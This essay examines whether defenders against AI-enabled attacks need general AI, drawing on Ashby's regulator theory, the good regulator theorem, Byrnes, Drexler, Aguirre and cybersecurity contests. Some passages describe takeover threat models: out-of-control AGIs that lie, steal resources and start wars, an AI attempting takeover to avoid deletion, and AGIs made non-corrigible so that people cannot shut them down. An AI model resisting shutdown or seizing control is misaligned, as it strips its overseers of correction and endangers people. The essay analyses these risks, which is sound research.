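### Regulators that build regulators

Ashby observed that making a regulator is itself regulation, because the maker has to end up with a machine that works rather than one of the many that don't. Every regulator therefore comes either from another regulator or from natural selection. This seems to imply that people could never build a defense with more capacity than their own.

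Ashby wrote that if a regulator R₁ builds a regulator R₂, the capacity of R₂ is not bounded by that of R₁. He compared the process to using a crane. The operator moves a small lever, and an engine lifts the load with energy from a supply that the operator only has to direct. A designer can likewise draw on random trials, or on information that the finished machine collects for itself.

Genes build brains in this way. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately. The genes instead build a brain that learns, and much of the remaining information comes from its surroundings.

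In Ashby's more practical example, 20 men must control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms. Adjusting every room by hand may be too much for them. If they become mechanics and maintain an air conditioner in each room, they may succeed, because each machine gets its information directly from the room. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be a regulator at a third level.

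Ashby hoped that people would use this method to build a regulator of "much more than human capacity" to deal with society's ills. He also suggested that solving problems might consist entirely of selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities, in which case people could amplify intelligence just as they amplify power. So he did not oppose the kind of machine that premise 4 calls for.

But building in two stages also weakens the conclusion that defense needs general AI. Once a general AI has built a filter or small classifier, it can run without that AI, as a verified program can. Engineers can test a small filter before installing it, and it needs little computing power on each of the millions of machines that run it. They still have to check for mistakes or hidden weaknesses that the AI introduced. Defenders may therefore need general intelligence to design filters, a task for which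 people already supply some of it, without needing it in every device.

How well narrow defenses protect a system depends on how fast attackers invent new kinds of attack. Suppose a new kind appears every 100 days and designers need 10 days to build a narrow defense against it, so the system is exposed 10% of the time. If AI lets attackers invent a new kind every 20 days, exposure rises to 50%. If designers then use AI to build each defense in two days, exposure falls back to 10%. In this example, the defender has to develop defenses faster, but each defense can remain narrow.

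Some attacks leave no time for a separate design stage. A phone fraudster can change the story after every answer, so a filter built from yesterday's calls may be useless. A general model that followed the conversation might notice the deception. A fixed rule that staff must hang up and call back on a known number would also stop many such attacks, without anyone having to judge the story.

### Whether a defender must model its attacker

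The good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to support general AI more strongly than the law of requisite variety does. If a defender must contain a model of whatever it regulates, a defender facing a general AI might seem to need a general AI inside it.

The theorem concerns a system with possible states S, a regulator with possible responses R, and outcomes Z. Each pair of state and response determines one outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator's response to each state may be random. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z).

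1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could use one response more often and the other less often. This would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal.
3. Making them more unequal lowers H(Z), so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single outcome from each state.
4. If several responses to a state give that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. Its response is then a function of the state, which Conant and Ashby write as h: S → R.

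For example, suppose outcome *a* has a probability of 60% and *b* has 40%, and that in one state, which occurs 20% of the time, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between them. The entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chooses *a* in that state, the probabilities become 70% and 30%, and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits.

The theorem proves that the simplest optimal regulator always responds the same way to the same state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the function h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. This is a very weak meaning of "model". If one response works for every state, h gives that response every time, so a kiosk that reboots every night regardless of what has happened to it could qualify.

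Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but they call them unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that their title and summary are badly misleading. A regulator that simply copied the state would also count as a model, and the proof assumes that the regulator can see the state perfectly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also reports criticism that the definitions are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

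Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator needs a model. The regulator receives some information now and has to store part of it until more arrives, keeping as little as it can while still making optimal decisions. The later information can present it with many different problems, enough that any difference in the probabilities it assigns to the system's states would change the best decision in at least one of them. The least it can store is then the full set of probabilities it should assign to those states.

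A defender that only has to decide whether to lock an account is far from this situation, because it can ignore everything about the attacker that doesn't affect that decision. One that must negotiate with the attacker, predict its next target and find its accomplices would have to know much more, so it is much closer.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result using a different meaning of "model". They show that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information arrives. However, the model may be trivial, and it depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the regulator's goal. This explains how simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model inside.

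The nearest result for general AI is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It applies to agents that can pursue a large set of simple goals in an environment they observe fully. If an agent does this well enough, its behavior contains the information needed to simulate the environment, and the paper gives methods for extracting it. This shows that generality requires a model of the world, but not that a defender has to be general, since a defender may have only one or two goals.

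None of these theorems requires a defender to model its attacker fully. Conant and Ashby's theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are constant or change slowly, but an intelligent attacker may change them as soon as it sees the defense. The theorem also treats randomness as unnecessary complexity, but randomness is useful to a defender that has to commit before the attacker moves.

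### General defenders or better tools

The strongest arguments for general defenders don't depend on Ashby's law. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) considers whether well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences) could protect the world from ones that nobody controls. He thinks the well-behaved AGIs would fail in many scenarios, even if they were powerful, because attack may be easier than defense, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

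An out-of-control AGI has some advantages that don't come from intelligence. According to a passage quoted in a comment by Max Ra, it can steal resources, lie to people, and start wars or pandemics, and it doesn't have to get many different people to agree on a plan. A defender with the same abilities would still have to obey the law and ask permission, so its effective variety, in the terms Chin and colleagues use, would be smaller than its intrinsic variety.

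Byrnes therefore considers extreme measures. One is to use friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning people couldn't correct them or shut them down. Another is to prevent anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary. If he is right, narrow tools are too weak, but general AI is also not enough unless people give up control over it. This supports part of premise 4 but makes its practical conclusion much less attractive.

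His argument is about attackers that could take over the world, and nobody has data on those. Early attackers may be weaker. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developers to delete it might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success. Another might attack because it overestimated its own strength. Defenders could learn from such failures, provided the first attack they see doesn't succeed.

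*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the best objection to premise 3. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services that each perform a task, including services that develop new ones, so no single part has to be a general agent. When an unfamiliar attack appears, the development services could build a system to deal with it. Developers could also set different AI systems to check and compete with one another, which would make a faulty system easier to notice.

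But a collection that can build a service for almost any task can take on most intellectual tasks, so it is general AI by the definition used so far. Drexler's subtitle also describes it as general intelligence. His proposal therefore changes what premise 4 requires more than it refutes the premise. A defender may need general ability somewhere in its organization without needing a single AI that has its own long-term goals and acts on its own. Drexler also warns that the same services could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous AGI.

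Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, which people often treat as one property. He would forbid AI that combines all three at or above the level of the best people. His rule would still permit AI with two of them, such as a very capable system that works in one field, or a general one that only answers questions. Engineers could combine such tools into larger systems that people can monitor and understand.

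For national security, he proposes one program that would use AI to help rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, and another to prove that AI systems have features such as an off switch. He thinks this would protect society's "enormous attack surface" better than a race to AGI. These measures are mostly structural constraints.

Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He notes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that even a seemingly narrow task like driving a car takes a lot of general knowledge to do reliably. His plan's greatest weakness here is that it assumes governments will stop everyone from building AGI by limiting computing power, so it doesn't address how to defend with tools alone against attackers who already have AGI.

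Byrnes and the other two therefore disagree partly because they are considering different situations. Byrnes asks what would stop an AGI that is already loose. Drexler and Aguirre ask what kind of AI people should build, and both allow for AI tools much stronger than today's security software. A defender facing criminals who have general AI is in between, since police, banks and other companies still limit what those criminals can do.

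### Tests of general and narrow systems

Defensive software was finding and repairing flaws before language models could do so well. In 2016 DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked one another's programs and patched their own without human help. The systems were narrow, built from fuzzers and other tools for analyzing programs. The contest showed that automated defense is possible without generality, but it used a deliberately simplified operating system, so it did not show that such defense would work on ordinary software.

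DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used more realistic software. In its final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

The finalists combined general-purpose language models with conventional fuzzers and analysis tools. This is evidence for the kind of mixed system that Drexler and Aguirre describe. The results don't show how much the language models contributed, because DARPA didn't also test the systems without them. No attacker adapted to the repairs either, whereas rival systems could in the 2016 contest.

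The most prominent case for general models is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software first. Mythos is a general model rather than a specialized security product, and Mozilla used an early version to find flaws in Firefox, which shows that such a model can be very useful to defenders. But Glasswing is a program for repairing software, and it had no control group of organizations that spent the same money and effort on narrower tools.

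Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The difference matters because defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers have to turn them into working exploits. Defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it, so the jump is useful to them too.

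Smaller models can find many software flaws. Simecek and colleagues tested inexpensive models that together found most of the known flaws, considerably more than the best one found alone. But every model tested in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* missed most of the harder flaws, so a collection of weaker models may still miss flaws that a stronger one can find.

Both tests specified which files the models should examine, which removes much of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 files and ten of them contain a flaw. A model that recognizes 70% of the flawed files and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones will report seven real problems and about 200 false alarms, which someone then has to sort. The model's score on the ten flawed files alone would not reflect the false alarms.

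A small language model is also a general AI. It can write a recipe or translate a letter, only less well than a large one. These tests therefore compare small general models with large ones, and are weak evidence about whether generality is necessary. Groß's comparison in Chrome's JavaScript engine is more relevant, because it includes a conventional fuzzer, Fuzzilli. Fuzzilli found about four-fifths as many vulnerabilities as the AI tool BigSleep, and each found many that the other missed. But Groß compared them on only one kind of software, where a crash clearly signals to the fuzzer that it has found something. A fuzzer gets no such signal when a hospital's software shows the wrong person a medical record.

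In a more decisive test, two teams would have the same budget and defend the same network for several months. One team could use general models during the attacks. The other could use them only beforehand, to build narrow tools, and would then have to rely on those tools. The attackers would have general AI and could change their methods after each failure. The results would show how often a defense needs new responses faster than its designers can supply them.
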